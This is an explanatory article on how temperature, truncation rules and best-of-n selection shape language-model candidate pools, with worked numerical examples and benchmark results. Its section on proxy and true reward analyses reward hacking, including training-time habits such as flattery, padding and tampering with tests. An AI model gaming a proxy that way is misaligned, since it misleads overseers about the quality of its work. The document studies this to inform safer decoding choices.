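# Ancestral sampling, temperature and top-k truncation: how decoding settings shape candidate diversity and reward-hacking risk

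## How candidates are generated and one is chosen

A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. Decoding settings are the rules for turning those probabilities into text. The best known are temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even, and truncation rules such as top-k, which allows only the k most likely tokens at each step. Many AI systems generate several responses to the same prompt, score each one, and return the one with the highest score. The score is an estimate of quality, and some poor responses score well. Whether a poor response reaches the user depends partly on its score and partly on how likely the decoding settings made it.

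### Tokens, logits and probabilities

The unit of text for a language model is the token, a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers, the logits, can be positive or negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

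p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ]

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for something a customer-service program might do next.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 12.182 | 0.637 |
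| escalate the case | 1.35 | 3.857 | 0.202 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.142 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.019 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The top two logits are 1.15 apart, which makes the first token about three times as likely as the second. The last token still has a probability of about 2%. Because an exponential is never zero, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, even those that would be absurd at that point.

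A response is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place. For a prompt x and a response y of m tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) × P(end | x, y₁, …, yₘ)

The last factor is the probability of a special end marker, which closes the response. These products shrink quickly as the response gets longer. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. The base distribution is the set of probabilities that the model gives to all possible responses before any decoding setting is applied.

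### Ancestral sampling

The product formula lets a program draw a response one token at a time, without listing all 10⁹⁴ possible responses, which would be impossible. The program computes the probabilities for the first token, draws a token according to them, appends it to the text, and repeats with new probabilities until it draws the end marker. To draw each token, it generates a random number between 0 and 1. In the toy vocabulary, a number below 0.637 selects "look up the order", a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects "escalate the case", and so on.

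Ancestral sampling draws each token from the model's own probabilities given the tokens before it, with the temperature at 1 and no truncation. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that this is mathematically the same as drawing a whole response from the base distribution. A response with a probability of 1% under the model will therefore turn up, on average, once in a hundred draws.

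Greedy decoding, the main alternative to sampling, picks the most likely token at every step. Under fixed conditions it produces the same response every time, so it cannot generate several different candidates.

Papers define "ancestral sampling" differently. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) uses the term only for sampling at temperature 1. In *Epsilon Sampling Rocks*, a study of machine translation, Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes (2023) use it for sampling without truncation at any temperature, and try values from 0.65 to 1.1. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) likewise applies it to texts sampled at temperatures from 0.70 to 1.15. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) uses the term most broadly, including even top-k sampling. The strict sense is the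 useful one for comparing decoding settings, because any other temperature, and any truncation that removes a token, changes the distribution from which responses are drawn. That distribution is called the sampler, and under strict ancestral sampling it is the same as the base distribution.

### The candidate pool and the selector

In systems that choose among several responses, a sampler first generates n candidate responses to one prompt, and a selector then picks one. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, calls this "generate-then-rank" and notes that it steers a model's output without changing the model's parameters. Welleck and colleagues stress that the sampler is interchangeable, so the same selector can work with temperature sampling, top-k sampling or any other method.

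Pools vary a good deal in size. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,024 translations of each sentence, while *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a study of reward models, used 600 responses per prompt, all sampled at temperature 1. Even a large pool may lack variety, because candidates are usually drawn independently and nothing discourages one from resembling another. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) gives the familiar example of pressing "regenerate" ten times and getting ten distinct texts that mostly express the same idea.

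One kind of selector is a learned reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that gives a single number for a response. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. A verifier is similar, but it estimates the probability that an answer is correct.

Translation researchers often use a quality metric instead. Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT, a neural network tuned on human judgments that compares a translation with a reference translation. A system translating a new sentence has no reference, so they used the candidates as references, scoring each candidate against the whole pool and choosing the one with the highest average score. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, takes a lot of computation because 1,024 candidates require about a million comparisons per sentence.

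For computer programs, the selector can use a set of tests. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), one model wrote 200 candidate programs for each problem, another wrote 100 small tests, and the selector chose the program that passed the most tests.

Majority vote doesn't need a second model or tests with known results. For a mathematics problem, the selector counts the final answers and returns the most common one. Programs are harder to count because two correct ones rarely have the same text. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) runs all the candidates on the same inputs, discards those that crash or time out, and keeps the program whose outputs agree most, on average, with those of the others.

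A reward model or a fixed set of tests scores each candidate independently of the others in the pool. Under majority voting or minimum Bayes risk decoding, a candidate's score depends on the other candidates, so changing the decoding settings changes the scores as well as which candidates are in the pool.

The simplest selection rule is best-of-n:

1. Draw n responses to the prompt independently from the sampler.
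2. Compute the score of each response.
3. Return the response with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

When n = 1, the score has no influence and the output is an ordinary sample. As n grows, the score is used to choose among more candidates and has more influence on what the user sees, so a larger n means stronger selection.

### Proxy reward and true reward

At an auction, each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid wins. Bids carry information about worth, but the winning bid tends to be an overestimate, so the winner overpays. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this "winner's curse" as a model of best-of-n. The bid corresponds to the proxy reward, which is the score the selector computes, and the item's worth corresponds to the true reward, which is the quality people want.

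Measuring true reward is expensive because people have to read the responses or write stricter tests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then compared proxy and gold reward over very large pools. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The design is convenient and gives clean curves, but its "true" reward is still the output of a neural network. Human ratings or exact answers are better evidence where they exist.

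### Reward hacking without training

Reward hacking, also called overoptimization, occurs when stronger selection keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with exact numbers in a toy case, where a model can give only five responses and either of two proxies, A or B, can be used.

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
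|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A ranks the three common responses correctly, scoring them at or slightly below their true rewards, but greatly overrates the two rare ones. A single draw has an expected true reward of 0.31. Best-of-n with proxy A raises this to 0.68 at n = 8, because a pool of eight usually contains b or c and seldom contains e. Increasing n to 100, with the model and proxy unchanged, raises the expected proxy reward to 0.95 but lowers the expected true reward to 0.29, slightly below that of a single draw.

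An imperfect proxy does not always cause such a decline. If a proxy overrated every response by the same amount, best-of-n would still return the truly best candidate, since it uses only the order of the scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for declines in existing pools of 32 responses per prompt, across five kinds of task and a range of learned reward models. They found few, all of them in code generation. However, pools of 32 cannot show what would happen at n = 1,000, and the researchers warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool size.

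"Reward hacking" more often refers to something that happens in training. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey cases in which developers adjust a model's parameters over many rounds to raise a proxy reward, which may come from human preferences, another AI model or automatic checks. The model learns habits that score well, such as padding, flattery, invented reasoning or tampering with the tests, and carries them into later tasks.

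Best-of-n selection leaves the model unchanged. If a reward model favours long answers, training against it makes the model long-winded, whereas best-of-n only keeps the longest of the answers the model would have written anyway. Wahi notes that a single best-of-n call can exploit a scorer's mistake without any persistent learning. The remedy also differs, because reducing n undoes the harm at once. The two forms of overoptimization are still related. Gao and colleagues measured it under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and in each case the gold reward rose and then fell.

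### What the sampler offers

A selector can only return a response that is in the pool. Ancestral sampling can in principle produce any response, because softmax gives every response a nonzero probability, but in practice n draws may be too few to include a given one. In the toy case, response e appears in about 4% of pools of eight and 39% of pools of a hundred. Temperature raises or lowers such probabilities, and truncation can set them to zero.

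Removing unlikely text would make selection safer with proxy A, but not with proxy B. With proxy A, a sampler that never produced d or e would leave c as the highest-scoring response, and a large n would then bring the true reward up to 0.90. Proxy B has its largest error on a, the most common response, so best-of-n does harm from the second draw onwards. Removing d and e would not help, since a would still score highest. A sampler can also be too narrow. If it produced only a and b, no selector could choose c, the best response. The effect of decoding settings on selection therefore depends on where a real model's good responses lie in the base distribution, and on whether the responses its proxy scores too highly are rare or common.

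## What temperature does to single tokens and to whole responses

Temperature is a positive number T by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax. The probability of token i becomes:

p_T(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … ]

At T = 1, the token probabilities are the ordinary softmax of the logits. Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between logits and shifts probability toward the likely tokens, and raising it does the opposite.

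### One token at three temperatures

Hydari and Iqbal work out their customer-service example, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, at three temperatures.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| deny the request | 0.08% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Raising the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 2 makes the last token about a hundred times more likely, but the order of the tokens never changes. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits divided by T. The logits of the first and last tokens differ by 3.5, so the first token is about 1,100 times as likely as the last at T = 0.5, 33 times at T = 1 and less than 6 times at T = 2.

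Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the token probabilities, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

As T approaches 0, all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, which gives greedy decoding. The formula fails at T = 0 because it divides by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, the limit splits the probability between them, whereas a greedy program typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary. As T grows without bound, every zᵢ/T approaches 0 and all tokens become equally likely. Each token would get 25% in the example and 0.002% in a vocabulary of 50,000, where the output would be noise.

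The toy vocabulary understates the danger of high temperatures, because a real vocabulary has thousands of unlikely tokens whose combined probability grows with temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 one token has a probability of 95% and 50,000 others share the remaining 5% equally, at one in a million each. The combined probability of those 50,000 tokens is 0.17% at T = 0.8, 34% at T = 1.2, 84% at T = 1.5 and 98% at T = 2. Real tails are uneven, which softens the effect, but the example shows how a modest rise above 1 can turn readable text into gibberish. Systems that use high temperatures usually truncate as well, and the result can depend on which step comes first.

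### Small risks over a long response

Call the unlikely tokens at each step the tail, and let ε be their combined probability. If ε is the same at every step, the chance that L steps all avoid the tail is (1 − ε)^L. The chance of drawing at least one tail token is therefore:

1 − (1 − ε)^L

The table gives this chance for three response lengths. Fifty tokens is a few sentences. Six hundred tokens is the average length of the answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, gave to competition problems in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025). The last column uses the maximum output length listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page, and few responses come near it.

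| Tail probability per step | 50 tokens | 600 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 45% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 72% |

A per-step risk that hardly matters in a short reply can thus become a near certainty in a long one. Temperature changes ε at each step, and the effect compounds over the response. If every step looked like the customer-service example, with "deny the request" as the tail, a 50-token response would contain at least one tail token 4% of the time at T = 0.5, 62% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 2.

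The formula is a simplification. In real text, ε varies from step to step and is tiny wherever the next token is nearly certain. A tail token also isn't always a mistake, since a rare synonym does no damage. But a bad token stays in the text, and the model computes all later probabilities from text that includes it. Hydari and Iqbal describe how, in systems that take actions, one different token can change which tool the system calls. The tool then returns a different result, and everything afterwards builds on it.

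For a system that chooses among candidates, the relevant length is the total number of tokens in the pool. A hundred responses of 600 tokens require 60,000 draws. With ε at 0.01%, about six of the hundred responses will contain a tail token, and a pool with none is very rare. The selector can still choose from the other 94, so the harm depends on how it scores those six.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening responses

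Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely, but Karan and Du call it a common misconception that the same holds for likely responses.

Suppose a model's first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each response that starts with A then has probability 0.06, while the one that starts with B has probability 0.4 and is the most likely response.

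At T = 0.5 the program squares the first-token probabilities, giving 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B. After rescaling, B has 31%, down from 40%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete responses instead gives 0.16 for the B response and 0.0036 for each of the ten A responses, which add up to 0.036. After rescaling, B has 82%.

Researchers call this second result a power distribution. It raises the probability of each complete response to a power a and rescales:

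P_a(y | x) = P(y | x)^a / [sum of P(y′ | x)^a over all responses y′]

At a = 1, this is the base distribution. A natural comparison is sampling at temperature 1/a, which raises each token's probability to the power a. In the example, the two methods differ more as a grows.

| Power a | Temperature 1/a | Share of B with temperature | Share of B with the power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
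| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% | 99.5% |
| no limit | towards 0 | towards 0% | towards 100% |

In the last row, greedy decoding always chooses A and produces a response with a probability of 6%, although one with a probability of 40% was available.

Temperature and the power distribution give different results because temperature rescales at every token, while the power distribution rescales only once, over complete responses (*Power-SMC*, 2026). Karan and Du explain that, to weigh a possible next token, temperature adds up the probabilities of all the responses that continue from it and then raises the total to the power a. The power distribution raises each response's probability to the power a before adding. It therefore gives less weight to a token whose probability is spread over many endings, because squaring, for example, shrinks ten small probabilities far more than one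 large probability with the same total.

The power distribution does not always raise the probability of the less likely first token. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a case with the same first-token probabilities, 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, but with more uncertainty after b than after a. One ending after a has a probability of 0.9, while two endings after b have 0.5 each. A temperature of 0.5 again gives the less likely token 31%, because it uses only the first-token probabilities. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses, as the power distribution does here, gives it 21%, compared with 82% in the earlier case.

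Low-temperature sampling therefore favors tokens that are likely at each step. The resulting pool may under-represent the responses that are most probable overall under the base distribution.

### What power sampling achieves

Drawing exactly from a power distribution is impractical, because, as *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) points out, the rescaling needs a sum over an exponentially large number of responses. Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which revises a draft repeatedly and needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two versions. With a = 4, it works like this:

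1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Accept the new version or keep the old one. The chance of acceptance rises with the new version's probability, with a correction for how readily the sampler proposes each version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

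With enough repetitions, this procedure would sample exactly from the power distribution. At the settings Karan and Du used, it generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with plain low temperature and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model on problems with known answers. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA), with one answer per problem.

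| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on two tasks and beat it on programming, without training or an answer checker. But low temperature alone, which requires no extra computation, provided roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain over the base model. The two methods differed more on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness judged by another language model. Low temperature lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29, while power sampling raised it to 8.59. For a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature did slightly better than power sampling on that test.

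Other researchers soon looked for approximations that need less compute. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) uses the fact that the power distribution's weight for a token is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor that depends on how concentrated the token's possible endings are. In the A and B example, this factor is 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The method estimates this factor from trial continuations. *Power-SMC* extends a population of partial responses together, reweighting them as it goes.

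Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that none of these methods gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. With a = 4, the Monte Carlo method behaved like a hill-climber, rarely accepting a change unless it made the text more probable. The population method started with 64 partial responses, but within 64 tokens a handful of them carried nearly all the weight.

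A much cruder procedure generates 16 responses in parallel at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Ordinary best-of-n, scored by average log-probability per token, reached 67.2%. Much of the benefit of power sampling therefore seems to come from selection, with the model's own likelihood as the proxy reward.

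Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution directly, to test how much the distribution itself helps. On MATH500, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, and on GPQA it improved from 35.1% to 41.0%. Phi-3.5-mini gained less on mathematics from this training than from Power-SMC. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers.

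The collapse happens because extra tokens make a whole response less likely. Adding 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each makes a response about 8 times less likely, and raising response probabilities to the fourth power increases that factor to about 4,600. Sampling exactly from the power distribution can therefore favour an answer because it stops early. Temperature doesn't penalise length in this way, because it rescales the probabilities at every step. The approximate samplers avoided the collapse only because they didn't fully reach the power distribution. Likelihood is a useful score for choosing among full-length answers but a bad one to optimise without limit, which is the usual pattern in reward hacking. This is one reason to treat whole-response sharpening as a change to the reward.

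Stronger sharpening also reduced the variety of candidates. Talwar and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of k answers was correct. For large k, the model solved more problems with a mild exponent of 1.5 than with no sharpening, but higher exponents led to fewer solved problems, so the best degree of sharpening depends on the number of candidates. Karan and Du saw no such loss with their sampler at a = 4, perhaps because it never fully reached its target distribution. Both studies used small open models, and neither shows how much a large reasoning model would gain.

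### Where high temperature does its damage

A single temperature applies equally to every position in a response, and the accumulation formula likewise uses a constant ε. Some later work on power sampling treats positions differently. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) skips stretches of text where the next token is nearly certain and restarts mostly at positions where the model's probabilities are spread out.

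*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that positions differ. It defines the sampling risk of a position as the accuracy from continuing greedily minus the expected accuracy from sampling one token there and then continuing greedily, which isolates the effect of a single random choice.

In one example, a shopper buys a pair of cleats priced at 30 yen, on sale for two-thirds of the price. The model correctly calculates that two-thirds of 30 is 20, then starts a sentence stating what the cleats cost. The next token is "20" with probability 0.68 and "30" with probability 0.32. Sampling "20" leads to the right total of 115, while sampling "30" leads the model to write "30 − 20 = 10" and arrive at 105. If those are the only two options, the sampling risk is 0.32.

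The harmful token here is the model's second choice, with almost a third of the probability, so it is not in the tail of the distribution. A truncation rule that keeps the two most likely tokens would keep it. Temperature can do harm through plausible but wrong tokens at decisive positions as well as through unlikely tokens.

Troshin and colleagues used this measure to build selective sampling, which decodes greedily at risky positions and samples at a high temperature elsewhere. To label positions, they took problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved with greedy decoding. At each position they tried each of the eight most likely tokens, completed the response greedily and checked the answer. They then trained a small classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations, so that generation needs no trial runs.

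Each method's score is the area under its curve of accuracy against diversity, plotted over a range of temperatures. Diversity is the share of distinct word sequences among the correct answers. On grade-school math problems (GSM8K), selective sampling scored 0.42 and the best of six standard methods scored 0.38. The scores were 0.47 and 0.40 on a variant with changed names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic), and 0.30 and 0.25 on harder pre-algebra problems. Selective sampling's advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew above that.

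At T = 1, the share of positions that needed greedy decoding was 2% on GSM8K, 10% on GSM-Symbolic and 37% on pre-algebra, if the paper's figures are read as fractions. The harm from sampling is therefore concentrated in a few positions on easy problems and spread over more positions on harder ones. The model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which positions were risky. Risk tended to be higher where probabilities were spread out, but switching to greedy decoding based on that spread did worse than using the trained classifier. This may be because an even spread can mean either that several wordings are equally good or that the model cannot reliably produce the right answer.

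The labels come only from problems that greedy decoding already solved, where a random choice can at best keep the answer right. The design therefore doesn't test whether a random choice might correct an answer that greedy decoding gets wrong, and that possibility is a main reason for drawing several candidates. The evidence also comes from one model and mostly from mathematics. The gain was slight on multiple-choice questions in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

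### Who can still set the temperature

Users of the leading commercial reasoning models mostly cannot set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and the service rejects some values with an error. An "effort" setting controls how deeply the model reasons before answering, but it does not replace temperature, because it does not set the shape of the token probabilities.

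OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so temperature is available on those models only with reasoning switched off.

The restriction has appeared before. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message from GPT-5 nano that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. According to OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic removed the sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7.

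Users of these models can still build a candidate pool by sending the same request several times, but they can't change the developer's sampling settings. When reasoning is on, OpenAI also tells developers to remove requests for token log-probabilities, so people outside the company can't use power sampling or choose the best of n responses by likelihood. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls all these settings.

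## How top-k and other truncation rules cut off unlikely tokens

Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to zero at each step and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It is meant to remove unlikely tokens, whose combined probability can be large even without a high temperature. Freitag and colleagues plot an example from an English-to-German translation model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Only five tokens have a probability of at least 2%, including the correct one, which ranks second with 19.3%. The probabilities of the remaining tokens add up to 21.4%, so ancestral sampling would choose one of them more than one time in five. Truncation rules differ in how they decide which tokens to remove.

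### Six rules

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. It comes from a 2018 paper on story generation by Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Ari Holtzman, Jan Buys and colleagues proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They blamed the poor quality of plain sampling on an "unreliable tail", and found that the set holding most of the probability usually contains one to a thousand tokens.

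Epsilon sampling keeps every token whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, called epsilon. John Hewitt, Christopher Manning and Percy Liang introduced it in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), along with a variant, eta sampling, that lowers the threshold when the model is uncertain:

threshold = the smaller of epsilon and √epsilon × e^(−h)

Here h is the entropy of the token distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. If N tokens are equally likely, e^(−h) is 1/N. Hewitt and his co-authors suggest thinking of epsilon as about 0.0009.

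Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. Andrew Baker had already shared the rule with hobbyists who run open models.

The two newest rules use logits instead of probabilities. Top-nσ, which Chenxia Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Min-k, from Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, sorts the logits from highest to lowest and looks for a steep drop near the top. For each position i it computes:

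wᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁) / (i × R)

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest logits. The rule keeps all tokens down to the position with the largest w. Dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top of the list. When all the logits are nearly equal, a fallback keeps at least 3/R tokens, rounded down.

The customer-service example, with probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, shows how the rules differ.

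| Rule | Cut-off in the example | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | second place | 2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | running total of 90% | 3 |
| Epsilon, 0.02 | probability of 2% | 3 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | probability of 6.4% | 3 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | logit of about 1.24 | 2 |
| Min-k | largest weighted drop, after first place | 1 |

Min-k keeps only "look up the order". The drop from third to fourth place (2.0) is larger than the drop from first to second (1.15), but the rule divides the larger drop by three. It therefore discards an option with a probability of 20%, so every candidate takes the same action at this step, whatever the temperature.

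### A peaked and a flat distribution

A fixed k suits some steps better than others. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts the word after "the refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" in a sentence about what causes a rainbow. The model assigns a probability of 98.3% to "light", 1.3% to "sunlight", 0.1% each to "water" and "sunshine", and at most 0.05% to each other word.

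Suppose a story introduces a new character and the model gives each of 200 suitable first names a probability of 0.5%, so the distribution is flat.

| Rule | Rainbow sentence | Character's name |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | "light" and 39 others | 40 names |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | "light" | 180 names |
| Epsilon, 0.02 | "light" | none |
| Epsilon, 0.0009 | "light", "sunlight", "water", "sunshine" | 200 names |
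| Min-p, 0.1 | "light" | 200 names |

In the rainbow sentence, top-k keeps "water" and dozens of worse words, but in the story it removes 160 good names that together hold 80% of the probability. A smaller k would remove more of the bad words from the rainbow sentence, but also more of the good names from the story. Top-p adapts much better to each distribution.

Epsilon sampling at 0.02 removes every name because none reaches 2%, so a program would need a fallback such as keeping the single most likely token. Eta sampling avoids this. With 200 equally likely names, e^(−h) is 0.005 and the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.07%, which keeps them all. Freitag and colleagues still prefer plain epsilon sampling for translation, where the source sentence limits the number of valid continuations.

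Top-p can keep many unlikely tokens when the tail is heavy. In the German example, the five leading tokens hold 78.6% of the probability, so a nucleus of 0.9 has to take another 11.4 percentage points from tokens that each have a probability below 2%. In another distribution that Freitag and colleagues plot, the nucleus needs almost 400 tokens to reach 0.9, many of them individually very unlikely. Epsilon sampling at 0.02 keeps only the five leading tokens in the German example, and rescaling then raises the correct one from 19.3% to 24.6%.

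Whether those 400 tokens are junk depends on the task. In a story, they could all be good continuations, and a truncation rule cannot distinguish the two cases from probability alone.

### Why the order of temperature and truncation matters

A program can apply temperature before truncation or after it. For top-k the order makes no difference, since temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. It makes no difference for top-nσ or min-k either. Dividing every logit by T also divides the standard deviation, the drops and the range by T, and the comparisons come out the same. (Min-k's fallback is an exception, because it depends on the size of R, so Ding and colleagues compute it before applying temperature.)

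Top-p, epsilon and min-p cut tokens based on their probabilities, which temperature changes. At T = 3, the probability of "light" in the rainbow sentence falls from 98.3% to 34.4%, and "sunlight" rises from 1.3% to 8.1%. The table shows the final chance of drawing "light" at T = 3.

| Rule | Truncation first | Temperature first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 100% | 38% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 100% | 81% |

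If truncation comes first, top-p and min-p both keep only the most likely word, which has 98.3% of the probability, so temperature has no effect. If temperature comes first, the six most likely words hold only 54% of the probability, so top-p keeps a long list of bad words to reach its 90% threshold, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

Min-p copes better with high temperatures than nucleus sampling does, but it still lets in less likely tokens as temperature rises. With a fraction of 0.1, min-p keeps tokens whose logits are within ln(10), or about 2.3, of the highest. If temperature is applied first, this margin becomes 2.3 × T, which is 6.9 at T = 3. The margin grows steadily with temperature, whereas the number of tokens in the nucleus can jump from one to thousands.

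The program llama.cpp truncates before applying temperature by default, while vLLM applies temperature first, so the same settings can define different samplers on different systems. Freitag and colleagues set their thresholds on the model's original probabilities, so their epsilon sampling keeps the same tokens at T = 2 as at T = 1.

### When truncation improves accuracy

The most careful test at ordinary temperatures is La Rosa's *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026). It covers thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered 50 grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and 50 harder multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), three times per sampling setting. Ten of the models also ran with truncation: top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05 and top-nσ at 1.0. All the main comparisons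 used the same program and prompts.

Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 17 to 38 percentage points in six of the thirteen models. The other seven lost at most 10 points. The table below compares Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are similar in size but come from different groups. The first row gives their accuracy without truncation, and the other rows give the change in percentage points under each truncation rule, with temperature applied first.

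| | Llama, T = 0.7 | Llama, T = 1.0 | Llama, T = 1.3 | Qwen, T = 0.7 | Qwen, T = 1.0 | Qwen, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Top-p | +3.5 | +6.3 | +9.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +5.0 |
| Top-k | +3.3 | +3.7 | +19.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| Min-p | +3.3 | +11.2 | +32.5 | −1.2 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| Top-nσ | +3.2 | +10.8 | +41.8 | −0.5 | +2.2 | +3.3 |

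Truncation greatly improved Llama's accuracy at T = 1.3 but made little difference to Qwen at any of the three temperatures. The math problems showed the same pattern at T = 1.3, with gains of 15 to 37 points for Llama and 1 to 4 for Qwen. The order of temperature and truncation also mattered. At T = 1.3, Llama with top-p scored 16.0% on MMLU-Pro with temperature applied first and 37.5% with truncation applied first. At 0.7 and 1.0, changing the order moved accuracy by at most 4 points on the seven models in the main experiment.

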